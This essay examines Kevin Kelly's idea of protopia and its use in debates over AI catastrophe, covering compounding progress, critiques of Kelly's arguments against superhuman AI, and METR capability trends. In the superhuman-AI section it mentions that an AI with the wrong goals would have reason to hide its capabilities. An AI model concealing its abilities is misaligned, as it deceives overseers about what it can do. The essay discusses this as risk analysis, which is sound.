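# Kevin Kelly's protopia and the debate over AI catastrophe

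## What Kelly means by protopia

Protopia is the American writer Kevin Kelly's word for a future that gets slightly better each year, creates new problems as it improves, and never reaches a finished state. He placed it between utopia, a society with no serious problems, and dystopia, a society with almost nothing but serious problems. The word began as a comment on technology in general, but it now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence because Kelly offers it both to people who expect AI to create an ideal world and to people who expect AI to end the present one.

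Kelly helped launch Wired magazine in 1993 and was its first executive editor until 1999. His books include *What Technology Wants* (2010) and *The Inevitable* (2016). He also keeps a blog called The Technium, named after his term for all human technology considered as one system.

### How the idea developed

Kelly described the idea of protopia before he used the word. In 2007 the website Edge asked its contributors what they were optimistic about. In *That We Will Embrace the Reality of Progress*, Kelly (2007) answered that, on average and over time, new solutions slightly outweigh new problems. He quoted Rabbi Zalman Schachter-Shalomi's remark that good exceeds evil in the world, "but not by much", and added that a small margin is enough once it compounds. If people create 1% more than they destroy each year, he wrote, there is progress. Much of this went into *Deep Progress*, a chapter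 of *What Technology Wants* (2010). The New York Times has dated the word protopia to that book, but the book's index has no entry for it and Kelly dates it to 2011.

Kelly published a short blog post that year, The Technium's *Protopia*. Eklof (2024), in *Protopia*, a talk in praise of the idea, dates the post to 19 May. Kelly was tired of critics who called him a technological utopian. He replied that he had never met a utopia he would want to live in, and that the world was heading for a state only a little better today than yesterday. In most of the rest of the post, he complained that people can no longer picture a future they would like, and he challenged readers to name one science fiction future that was both plausible and desirable. He is still trying to supply one himself. In *Over the long term, the future is decided by optimists*, Kelly (2026) describes work on scenarios for a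 "Desirable 100-year Future", full of AI, genetic engineering and constant monitoring, in which he would be glad to live.

By 2016, Kelly's emphasis had moved from where the world is going to how it changes. In a passage from *The Inevitable* quoted in Moros's notes on the book, he calls protopia "a state of becoming, rather than a destination" and says that we have already arrived in it. The fullest statement came a decade later in his July 2026 essay *Protopia*, where he says he had been talking about the idea for over ten years without ever writing out his description of it.

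### The definition

In his 2026 essay, Kelly describes protopia as a plausible and desirable future that improves slightly each year, perhaps by 1 or 2%. Gains this small are too small to notice as they happen, but they matter because each year's gain builds on the last. Kelly thinks roads, libraries, laws, literacy and health care all accumulated this way. He adds that the gains compound only if nothing interrupts them.

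Kelly's definition of protopia includes new problems as well as gains. Ships brought shipwrecks and cheap food brought obesity. Industrial farming solved the problem of subsistence agriculture but created what he calls a storm of others. More powerful inventions bring more powerful problems, so he expects AI, as the most powerful technology so far, to produce the greatest problems people have ever had. Those problems will call for further inventions, which will bring problems of their own, and Kelly doesn't expect problems to decrease overall. So protopia has no end state. The "pro" comes from "progress" and "proceed", and he also hears "prototype" in it.

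Kelly argues that each cycle of solutions and new problems leaves people with slightly more options than they had before, though he acknowledges that the cycle could otherwise be a treadmill. Three hundred years ago, most people could be a farmer or a farmer's wife, or maybe a blacksmith or a baker. Today someone who leaves the farm for the city might become a chef, a mathematician or a web designer. Kelly considers a year better than the one before if it adds more choices and possibilities than it removes, so he advises doing things that widen options, such as investing in science, and avoiding things that narrow them, such as war.

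### What protopia is not

Kelly rejects utopia as both impossible and undesirable. He thinks it is impossible because the friction of new problems drives advancement and every benefit carries a cost. He thinks it is undesirable because people keep changing their minds about what matters most, so a society built around one fixed set of values would soon bore them. A utopia for some people would also be a prison for others. He rejects utopia even as an ideal to steer by without expecting to reach it, because the ideal hides the trade-offs. By contrast, he thinks dystopia is possible but unlikely.

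The contrast with the status quo is less clear. In 2011 Kelly listed the status quo among the places the world is not going, yet he also says that we live in protopia now. These claims are consistent if "status quo" means staying at today's standard of living and "protopia" means continuing to improve as the world has lately. But on this reading, protopia is Kelly's description of the last few centuries, his forecast for the next ones and the goal he urges people to aim at, and evidence for the description is not automatically evidence for the forecast.

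Protopia's closest counterpart in political philosophy is the piecemeal engineering that Karl Popper defended in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper wanted reformers to find and fight the most urgent evils one at a time instead of rebuilding society to a blueprint, partly because people can learn from a small reform and undo it if it fails. Kelly also distrusts blueprints. In his similar account of steering technology, people watch what an invention does, invent a remedy for the harm, then compare the remedy's harms with the old ones.

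Still, Popper was recommending a method to policymakers, whereas Kelly is making a claim about the sum of what everybody does, and most people follow no method. Kelly also measures progress by options gained, while Popper would measure it by evils removed, so a new kind of job or gadget can count as progress for Kelly without relieving anyone's suffering.

Other writers soon adapted the word. Within months of Kelly's post, the World Future Society (2011) reported that the futurist Heather Schlegel wanted something less passive. She argued that protopians should actively tackle big problems and develop new tools and ways of thinking to do so. The pseudonymous philosopher Hanzi Freinacht made a larger change. In the passage *Protopia*, Freinacht calls a society protopian if it has the capacity to become incrementally better, and contrasts this with a dystopia in which people are stuck in a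 recurring pattern of suffering. On that reading, a society could be protopian even in a year when conditions got worse, as long as people were free to fix things.

### The arithmetic of 1%

Kelly's version relies on compound interest. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original size after *t* years. Kelly has at various times said that 0.1%, 1% or 2% is enough for progress, and these rates produce very different amounts of growth over time.

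| Yearly gain | After 70 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.07 times | 1.11 times | 1.35 times |
| 1% | 2.0 times | 2.7 times | 19.8 times |
| 2% | 4.0 times | 7.2 times | 380 times |

An imperceptible yearly gain can transform a society over a few lifetimes, but a gain ten times smaller, which Kelly says would be enough, leaves the world only about a third better off after three centuries.

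A more serious problem is that Kelly treats two different claims as one, that people create 1% more than they destroy and that the world gets 1% better each year. In *Deep Progress* he moves from the first to the second within a few lines. Suppose the world has a stock *S* of good things, and in one year people create *C* and destroy *D*. The stock then grows by (*C* − *D*)/*S*. If people create 1% more than they destroy, *C* is 1.01 × *D*, and growth is 0.01 × *D*/*S*. That equals 1% only when *D* equals *S*, meaning that people destroy everything they have each year and rebuild it with 1% extra. If they instead start with 1,000 units, destroy 100 and create 101, they end the year with 1,001, a gain of 0.1%. A century at that rate adds about 10%.

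The split between good and bad in the 2026 essay has a similar problem. Kelly reasons that if people create 1% more than they destroy, the world can be 49% bad and 51% good. A 1% surplus actually gives a split of about 50.25 to 49.75, and a split of 51 to 49 requires creating about 4% more than is destroyed. That difference could be excused as rounding, but the change in what the percentages describe is harder to excuse. In 2010 they were shares of the changes that happen in a year, whereas in 2026 they are shares of the world itself, and a world that is 51% good this year and 51% good next year has not improved on that measure. Neither split determines a growth rate, because neither comes with a figure for how much changes each year relative to what already exists.

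Kelly also doesn't say what unit one would count to tell whether the world had improved by 1% or by 3%, and in 2010 he admitted that he did not know the true percentage. Without a unit, even the time period can change. Eklof at one point speaks of improvement of perhaps a tenth of a percent a day, which would compound to 44% a year.

Kelly's own history also fits badly with a steady rate. In the 2010 chapter he describes a measurable rise over hundreds or even thousands of years, but later in the same chapter he writes that a peasant in 1650 lived almost exactly as a peasant had in 1650 BCE. Even an improvement of 0.1% a year over those 3,300 years would have made the later peasant's life about 27 times better. His explanation, that science and industry changed the pace some 300 years ago, is reasonable, but it makes compounding progress a recent development rather than a general law of culture.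 The percentages are best taken as an illustration of how small gains could add up, not as measurements.

### Problems, benefits and options

Kelly's statements also seem to conflict on whether protopia involves a surplus of good. He claimed a small surplus in 2007 and 2010, but in the 2011 post he wrote that a protopia contains "as many new problems as new benefits". In 2026 he claims a surplus again. If problems and benefits were equal, there would be no surplus to compound.

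In *The Technium*, a conversation for Edge, Kelly (2014) concedes that each new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves, and that most people would call the result a wash. He gives the example of the first stone hammer, which its owner could use to kill somebody or to build a shelter. Nobody had that choice before the hammer existed, and Kelly holds that having the choice is good in itself, whatever the owner does with it. In his view, the power to do harm and the power to do good grow together and roughly cancel, but the new choice tips the balance very slightly toward good. He allows that new technology sometimes eliminates old choices, but says the net number rises, and he thinks this gain has compounded into civilization.

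This makes the two claims consistent, because problems can match benefits one for one while options still grow. But the surplus now depends entirely on the premise that an extra choice is always worth something, which isn't obvious. The choice the hammer brings belongs to the person holding it, and someone hit with it gains nothing from the fact that it could have built a shelter. This reasoning may also count the same value twice, since much of the value of being able to build comes from actually building things, which is already counted as a benefit. Kelly could reply that freedom has value apart from its results. Many people would agree, but that is a moral position that can't be established by counting inventions.

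Kelly's evidence that people value options is their behaviour, which in 2007 he called the only evidence there is. People leave villages for cities, and few go back, although they could. He put the number moving at a million a day in 2007 and a million a week in 2010. The 2010 chapter adds four more kinds of evidence: longer, healthier, richer and better-educated lives; the many new goods that people buy in preference to old ones; a widening circle of moral concern; and the long evolution of life from simple to complex, which he says supports the case without proving it.

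The figures on health, education and wealth are the strongest of these, because they would count as improvement whether or not one accepts Kelly's view of options. The growing number of goods is weaker evidence. Kelly and his daughter counted about 6,000 kinds of object in their house, and he compares his household with that of Henry VIII, whose officials listed 18,000 objects at his death. But he concedes that photographs of a Guatemalan and an Icelandic family with all their possessions can't show which family is happier.

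Migration is some evidence of what migrants prefer, though Kelly himself describes exceptions, such as forest peoples who lose their land to logging and have no village to return to. He thinks such cases are a small part of the whole, and he may well be right. But a move to the city reflects only what the city offers the person who moves. It doesn't reflect harm to others, including people who live beside the dangerous, polluting mines that Kelly counts among the hidden downsides of the objects in his own house.

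## How Kelly and other optimists apply protopia to AI

Kelly has never set out his view of AI as a formal argument, but his 2026 essay and his interviews add up to one with four steps:

1. The long record of technology shows net improvement.
2. AI continues that record. As the most powerful invention so far, it will also cause the greatest problems.
3. People's capacity to solve problems grows faster than the problems do.
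4. So the remedy for harmful AI is better AI, not a halt.

The evidence for step 1 is Kelly's general evidence for protopia, and the figures on health, wealth and education do support it. But they record only what happened, so they could all be correct even if the world has become more dangerous. Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* (2020) accepts that outcomes have improved but objects that technology has also added a "grim left tail" of possible catastrophes without precedent in history.

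On step 2, Kelly called AI underhyped overall in a 2023 interview, Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*. He predicted that it would change society more than electricity and fire did, though over centuries. The slow pace matters to him because it leaves time to adjust. He told Leyden, in *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI*, that invention is fast at the frontier but adoption lags because people have to reorganise their work around each new tool. For example, driverless taxis already carry passengers, but moving most transport to driverless vehicles would mean reworking traffic lights and parking.

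That is plausible for jobs and traffic, but less reassuring about AI doom, the view that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity. A company could build a dangerous new system long before most businesses had reorganised around the previous one. On this point Kelly relies instead on his rejection of the Singularity, the idea that AI will soon surpass human intelligence and then reprogram itself to become exponentially smarter.

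Kelly's own wording of step 3 is weaker than the version above. He ends his essay by predicting that the future will be a little better because our ability to solve problems "is greater than we thought". If that ability grew faster than the problems, people would gradually work through the backlog, but Kelly doesn't expect problems to decrease. He only needs solutions to keep up well enough for options to keep growing. History supports this for the problems people have had so far, but it doesn't guarantee when solutions will arrive. A remedy usually comes after the harm, and Kelly expects it to take decades to understand the true benefits and drawbacks of today's language models.

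Kelly states step 4 in a Big Think video, where he says the answer to problems caused by new technology is not less technology. For AI, he says, the answer is "to make better AI", not to stop it. "Better" could mean more capable or safer, and an AI can be one without the other. In 2023 he said it was not difficult to program ethical guidelines into AI, since they are "just more code", and that the hard part was agreeing on whose ethics to use. People do disagree about ethics, but developers don't write a modern language model's values line by line. They train the model and then test how it behaves, which is less certain. Kelly told Leyden he also prefers a future with many small AIs, controlled by many people, that work with human workers instead of replacing them.

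Even if the first three steps are right, they don't rule out a halt. A pause could make AI better if developers used the time to fix what they had already built. Kelly rejects that option because of his view of how people learn about technology.

### Learning by use

Kelly thinks people find out what a technology does by using it, so he would steer it by watching its effects, remedying the harms and watching again. Each time, he would compare the new harms with the old ones, often by asking "compared to what?" He told Noahpinion that mercury fillings harmed some people but were a miracle compared with cavities.

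In the same interview he said that users steer technology by choosing what to use or avoid, governments by regulating, and inventors by building fixes. He accepts that regulation is often necessary. But he thinks first impressions of a new technology are almost certain to be wrong, so early rules tend to slow it more than they steer it, and he wants more than precautionary evidence before governments act. His model case is DDT. Farmers had poisoned wildlife by spraying it across whole plantations, and the remedy was to redirect it to careful use in villages, where small amounts killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

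Kelly gives the theory behind this in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*. He adapted the idea from the futurist Max More, who drafted his version in 2004, and cut More's ten principles to five. Both men were responding to the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back a new technology until it is shown to be harmless. Kelly objects that cautious early tests reveal only the direct effects. People first worried that car engines would explode or brakes would fail. The larger harms, such as pollution and long commutes, appeared only when cars were everywhere, and no laboratory test could have revealed them.

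Kelly's five rules are to anticipate a technology's effects by every available means, including science fiction; keep testing it for as long as people use it; rank risks, putting known harms ahead of hypothetical ones and counting the risks of inaction; compensate people quickly for actual damage; and redirect harmful technologies instead of prohibiting them.

The rule about ranking harms matters most for AI doom. Kelly wants people to imagine as many horrors as glories, but he says that anticipation should not be a judgment. On this view, people should imagine extinction by AI but rank it below every harm already observed, as long as it stays hypothetical. That is reasonable where a society can survive the first bad case and study it, but critics of protopia doubt that this holds for AI.

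The rule against prohibition has weaker support. Kelly points out that bans have not eliminated nuclear weapons and have only moved genetically modified crops to other continents. These cases show that bans don't fully stop a technology, but an imperfect ban can still reduce the number of people or countries that have something dangerous. The DDT case doesn't clearly support the rule either, because redirecting DDT to malaria meant stopping farmers from spraying it on crops, which is a ban on one use.

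### The Amish example

Kelly's favourite example of deliberate choice is the Amish, American religious communities known for refusing cars and mains electricity. In *Amish Hackers*, written for The Technium around 2009, he describes workshops full of power tools that run on compressed air from a diesel engine, and a 14-year-old girl in a bonnet operating a $400,000 computer-controlled milling machine.

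An Amish enthusiast who wants to try a new technology asks his bishop. The bishop may agree, on condition that the man gives it up if the community decides it isn't helping him or is hurting others. His family, neighbours and bishops then watch what happens. The Amish began using mobile phones this way, after two ministers who were also building contractors asked for them. The bishops had the ministers keep the phones in their hired drivers' vans. The elders ruled out credit cards after a trial period because some farmers ran up debts that their families had to help repay. The Amish always judge a technology by whether it strengthens family and community and keeps them at some distance from the outside world.

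In the Big Think video, Kelly says what matters for protopia is that the Amish have shared criteria at all, whereas most people choose technologies one by one and without much thought. The example also fits his principle of judging by experience. It fits badly in other ways, because the Amish start from "no", ban more than they adopt, and have bans that hold well enough for a bishop to withdraw permission years later. Kelly reports that this prohibition works for them.

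The Amish also adopt technologies about 50 years after everyone else, by Kelly's estimate, when the rest of the country has tested them and their drawbacks and benefits are clear. Humanity as a whole has no other group to test advanced AI first. Kelly acknowledges that he doesn't know whether the method could work outside Amish communities, because other people are good at trying things and bad at giving them up as a group.

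### Why Kelly discounts dystopia

Kelly thinks people overrate the chance of a dystopia, partly because of films. A peaceful future makes a dull story, so nearly every film about the future is set in a bad one, and the films with robots end badly. He calls this a century of training in a single vision of the future.

He is probably right that films shape what people picture, but a fear that comes from films can still be justified. Many AI researchers share it. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more. Films may have influenced these researchers too, and a survey of opinion doesn't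 measure risk, but answering their concern takes more than pointing to the history of film.

Kelly also argues from entropy that bad futures are easier to imagine than good ones, because there are millions of ways to break something and only a few ways to get it right. That explains the imbalance in people's imaginations, but it also implies that failure is likelier than success unless people work to prevent it. Kelly could reply that people do work to prevent it, since civilization has grown for centuries despite the same imbalance. He grants that dystopian visions are useful because they prompt people to build safeguards. If so, fear has helped civilization keep growing, and dismissing it would be a mistake by his own reasoning.

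In the Big Think video he adds that dystopias don't last, because when society breaks down, warlords soon impose order out of greed, though not an order most people would prefer. This argument assumes that people survive the collapse. It also treats dystopia as lawlessness, but a stable tyranny is already orderly, and so would be a world in which AI systems had permanently taken control from people.

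### The "rapture of the nerds"

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Coxon wrote that the two companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees backed him in a personal capacity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Samuel Marks said the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed, but competition kept them building it.

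*Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026), published two days later, presents a conversation with Kelly against these warnings, though the remarks it quotes are about AI discussion in general. Kelly told Gilman that "there is something to 'the rapture of the nerds'" and that he found it "kind of silly" when people say AI will either bring heaven on earth or kill everyone, with nothing in between. He also argued that a singularity is visible only in retrospect. His example was language, since no early human noticed that speech was about to reorganise society. Gilman adds that every moment on an exponential curve looks like the one just before the steep rise.

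Kelly's complaint describes some of the talk about AI well, but not the warnings Gilman sets beside it. Hubinger's figure is compatible with a chance of nearly 90% that humanity survives the decade, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Both numbers leave plenty of room for outcomes between the extremes. The people giving these warnings claim that a bad outcome is likely enough to worry about, and a resemblance to religious prophecy has no bearing on whether they are right. The argument about hindsight can also support their concern, because if nobody can recognise a singularity from inside it, the lack of an obvious one is not much comfort.

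### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has defended a similar optimism at greater length. He mentions Kelly's word in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book on human progress, but prefers a label from the Swedish data expert Hans Rosling. In an interview with the New Statesman (2018), Pinker called himself a "serious possibilist", someone who thinks that knowing progress is possible helps people achieve it.

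Like Kelly, Pinker worries about how gloomy forecasts affect people. In a passage of his book quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, he cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they love. This shows that the two attitudes go together, but it doesn't show that warnings cause selfishness.

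By 2023 Pinker was criticising AI doom more directly. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that these discussions are "unmoored" from real AI and the history of technology, among other fields, and that they stack one dubious assumption on another. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

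Alexander takes such scenarios seriously. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast with one ending in which a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

Their first disagreement is about what intelligence is. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes Pinker's view that the pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can rise from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Kelly makes a related argument in his 2017 essay on superhuman AI.

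Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point pass humans. He says he needs nothing more philosophical than that. He adds that the models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills, which looks more like a general ability than a set of separate mechanisms. Reviewing Pinker's record, he notes that in 2022, when GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander reports that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

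Alexander clearly has the stronger argument about the trend in ability. Pinker's point about experiment still holds, since a more intelligent system may still have to wait for results from the physical world. Growing ability also doesn't by itself establish AI doom. An AI that could kill everyone would also need a reason to do it, whether from its own goals or from someone's instructions, and people would have to fail to stop it.

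Pinker's dismissal of the extinction odds as "moods with decimal points" also has some merit, because nobody can derive them from a record of past cases. But if the odds are unreliable, the true risk could be higher as well as lower, and Kelly's 1% a year has no firmer basis. The quoted phrase appears in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter by Robbins (2026), which argues that Alexander and Pinker both see AI as dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. If so, Kelly's opposition to stopping AI does not separate optimists from pessimists.

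### Who else is a protopian?

Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, has adopted the word "protopia" more fully than Pinker. He used it in the title of the last chapter of *The Moral Arc* (2015), his book on moral progress. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), he hosted Pinker on his podcast to discuss whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. A person could share these doubts about AI doom without expecting the world to improve every year.

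The investor Marc Andreessen named Kelly as one of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. But Andreessen wants to accelerate AI and argues that slowing it down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, whereas Kelly wants to keep going without hurrying. Kelly told Noahpinion that agreement on where to steer AI would come very slowly, and he seemed to think this slowness should be compulsory.

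The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to Kelly on the pace of change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. But they don't promise that the result will be better, and gradual change can also make things worse.

In *A Protopian Vision for the Age of Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer nomadsvagabonds tries to combine protopia with the superintelligence that Kelly doubts. The writer imagines a network of superintelligent systems that runs food production, energy and logistics while people look for new sources of meaning. The path there brings new problems, including mass unemployment and a severe depression. But nomadsvagabonds assumes from the start that someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend. For those who fear AI doom, whether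 anyone will solve it is the main question.

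## Kelly's case against superhuman AI, and the replies

Kelly's forecast for AI assumes that the world will keep changing at roughly the pace it has in the past. "We don't need a singularity to have a better world", he writes in his 2026 essay on protopia, because people can creep toward abundance. But a singularity could happen even if people don't need one. If AI could abruptly pass human ability, three centuries of small gains would be a poor guide to the next decade, and people might have no time to watch the effects and invent remedies. So Kelly needs a separate reason to think this won't happen.

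He gave one in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. The essay lists five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover and answers them with five claims, which Kelly calls heresies:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
2. Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either.
3. Cost will limit the copying of human thought in other materials.
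4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He argues that superintelligence could exist even if all of Kelly's five claims were true, because a machine doesn't have to be human-like or unlimited to outperform people. That is logically correct, but the claims could still make superintelligence less likely or slower to arrive, so each needs its own answer.

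### Many dimensions

Kelly argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but it has other abilities that are weaker than ours. Kelly thinks AIs will be similar. Calculators already beat people at arithmetic, and he expects AIs to exceed us in many more ways, but he predicts that no single AI will do everything better. He compares AIs to industrial machines, which as a class outdo the human body at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

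Felten answers with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them. There is no doubt that they are better at the job, even though it has many dimensions.

Suppose a mind's abilities form a list (*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ), and mind A outranks mind B if A is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs can be ranked and others can't. Neither a squirrel nor a human outranks the other, because each is better at something. Kelly concludes that no two minds can be ranked, but his examples show only that some pairs can't be. An AI that was better than people at everything on the list would be smarter than humans in a clear sense.

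A commenter on Felten's post objected that we know and can measure the component skills of centre fielding, but have no comparable list for intelligence. The lack of a list makes it harder to tell when a machine has passed us, but it doesn't prevent a machine from doing so.

A blogger called Kaura argues in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that, to be dangerous, an AI would only need to beat people at the skills that matter for predicting and influencing the world. It could still achieve its goals if it were worse than a squirrel at finding acorns and worse than us at many human skills.

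Kelly is now less certain about the first claim. In August 2026, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Without a theory of intelligence* that science has no theory of intelligence and doesn't know how to measure it, or whether it is "one dimension or many". In 2017 he had stated flatly that intelligence is not a single dimension, though he allowed that someone might discover a universal measure. He still expects people to invent thousands of new kinds of mind.

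### General-purpose minds

Kelly's second claim is that every mind involves trade-offs. Human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so he places it in a corner of the space of possible minds, not at the centre. He grants that engineers could build "a Swiss-army knife type of thinking", but says that it would do many things passably and none very well, and that specialised tools would outperform it.

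The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defended this view in a 2017 essay that he later updated for The Intrinsic Perspective. He cites David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that any algorithm's advantage on one class of problems comes with a disadvantage on another. Hoel admits that the theorems are of limited use because they cover all possible problems, including random ones that nobody would want to solve. He relies instead on a looser principle from evolution. No organism could tolerate heat better than deep-sea vent bacteria, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal known for its hardiness) and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks a mind that excelled at everything is impossible for the same reason.

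Kaura accepts that trade-offs exist but doubts that humans are anywhere near the point where they become a serious constraint. Human civilization is already a fair approximation of Hoel's impossible organism, since people could clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they wanted to, while tardigrades couldn't clear it of people. People who are good at one mental task also tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what a strict trade-off would predict. And an AI might switch between styles of thinking to suit the task, which people do badly.

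Hoel also thinks specialists would outcompete a generalist, which suggests people could use narrow AIs to keep a general one in check. Kaura replies that a sufficiently capable generalist would also be better than people at building specialists, and that people might not know which ones they needed.

Events have gone against the stronger form of Kelly's claim. In a later note to his essay, Hoel concedes that single AI agents now do well across many tasks and expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still considers true superintelligence impossible. In *Most Improbable Agent of You* (October 2026), Kelly described the leading models as "generalists" trained on everything, for everyone, for all problems. He meant this as a criticism, because he would like a personal AI as unusual as its owner. That is a reason to want other kinds of AI as well, but it doesn't show that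 general ones must stay mediocre.

### Copies and limits

The third claim concerns what AI would run on. Kelly points out that any computer can carry out any computation only if it has unlimited memory and time. In practice, a silicon chip might run a human-like mind far too slowly to be useful. He concludes that very human-like thought requires something very like human brain tissue, and that making a human, "something we can do in nine months", would then be cheaper.

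This may be right, but superintelligence doesn't require a copy of a human mind. Kelly partly agrees, since he considers the alienness of AI its chief asset. But if silicon minds will be as unlike ours as he expects, that is one more reason to worry about what they will want. Kaura notes that a nonhuman intelligence won't share the values people find obvious unless someone manages to build them in.

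Kelly's fourth claim is that intelligence must be finite because every other physical quantity is, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at or near the maximum. Calculators and search engines, which he uses as examples himself, are partial counterexamples because they passed us long ago at arithmetic and recall. Kaura adds reasons to think that evolution stopped well short of the limit. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, brains use a lot of energy, and neurons much smaller than ours would start to misfire at random. Computers have limits too, but nothing suggests that those limits are at the human level. A reader of Hoel's essay compared intelligence to speed, since machines can be much faster than people even though nothing can outrun light.

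In his August 2026 essay, Kelly says a theory of intelligence might reveal whether today's language models have reached 1% or 90% of what their chips could physically support. Without knowing that figure, nobody can say that the limit is near. His 2017 list of possible minds also includes one "capable of creating a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind", which is what believers in a singularity expect.

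### Is AI's ability growing exponentially?

Kelly also said in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" that AI's intelligence, by any measure, was growing exponentially, by which he meant doubling at regular intervals. He found such growth only in the resources that people put into AI. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that AI advances one level at a time, and each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

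Kaura largely conceded the point but thought it gave little comfort. Steady or irregular improvement could still outpace people's ability to follow what an AI was doing, and an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to hide how capable it was.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now has a measure of output that does double regularly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase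 each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Kelly may have been right about the evidence available in 2017, since METR's trend starts two years later, but his claim is no longer true. The trend also looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

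Still, a model whose horizon has doubled is not twice as intelligent. METR's usual calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human:

*difficulty* = *a* + *b* × log(*human time*)

On this assumption, every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Progress that is exponential when measured in hours is then linear when measured in difficulty, which is close to what Kurzweil told Kelly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, and found that the doublings do not add quite equal amounts of difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

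The result also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Those figures describe older models, but performance is still uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

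One likely cause is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful answers and works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration on several measures after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues found that performance on those tasks is still improving.

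Real work is messier than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths projected from METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

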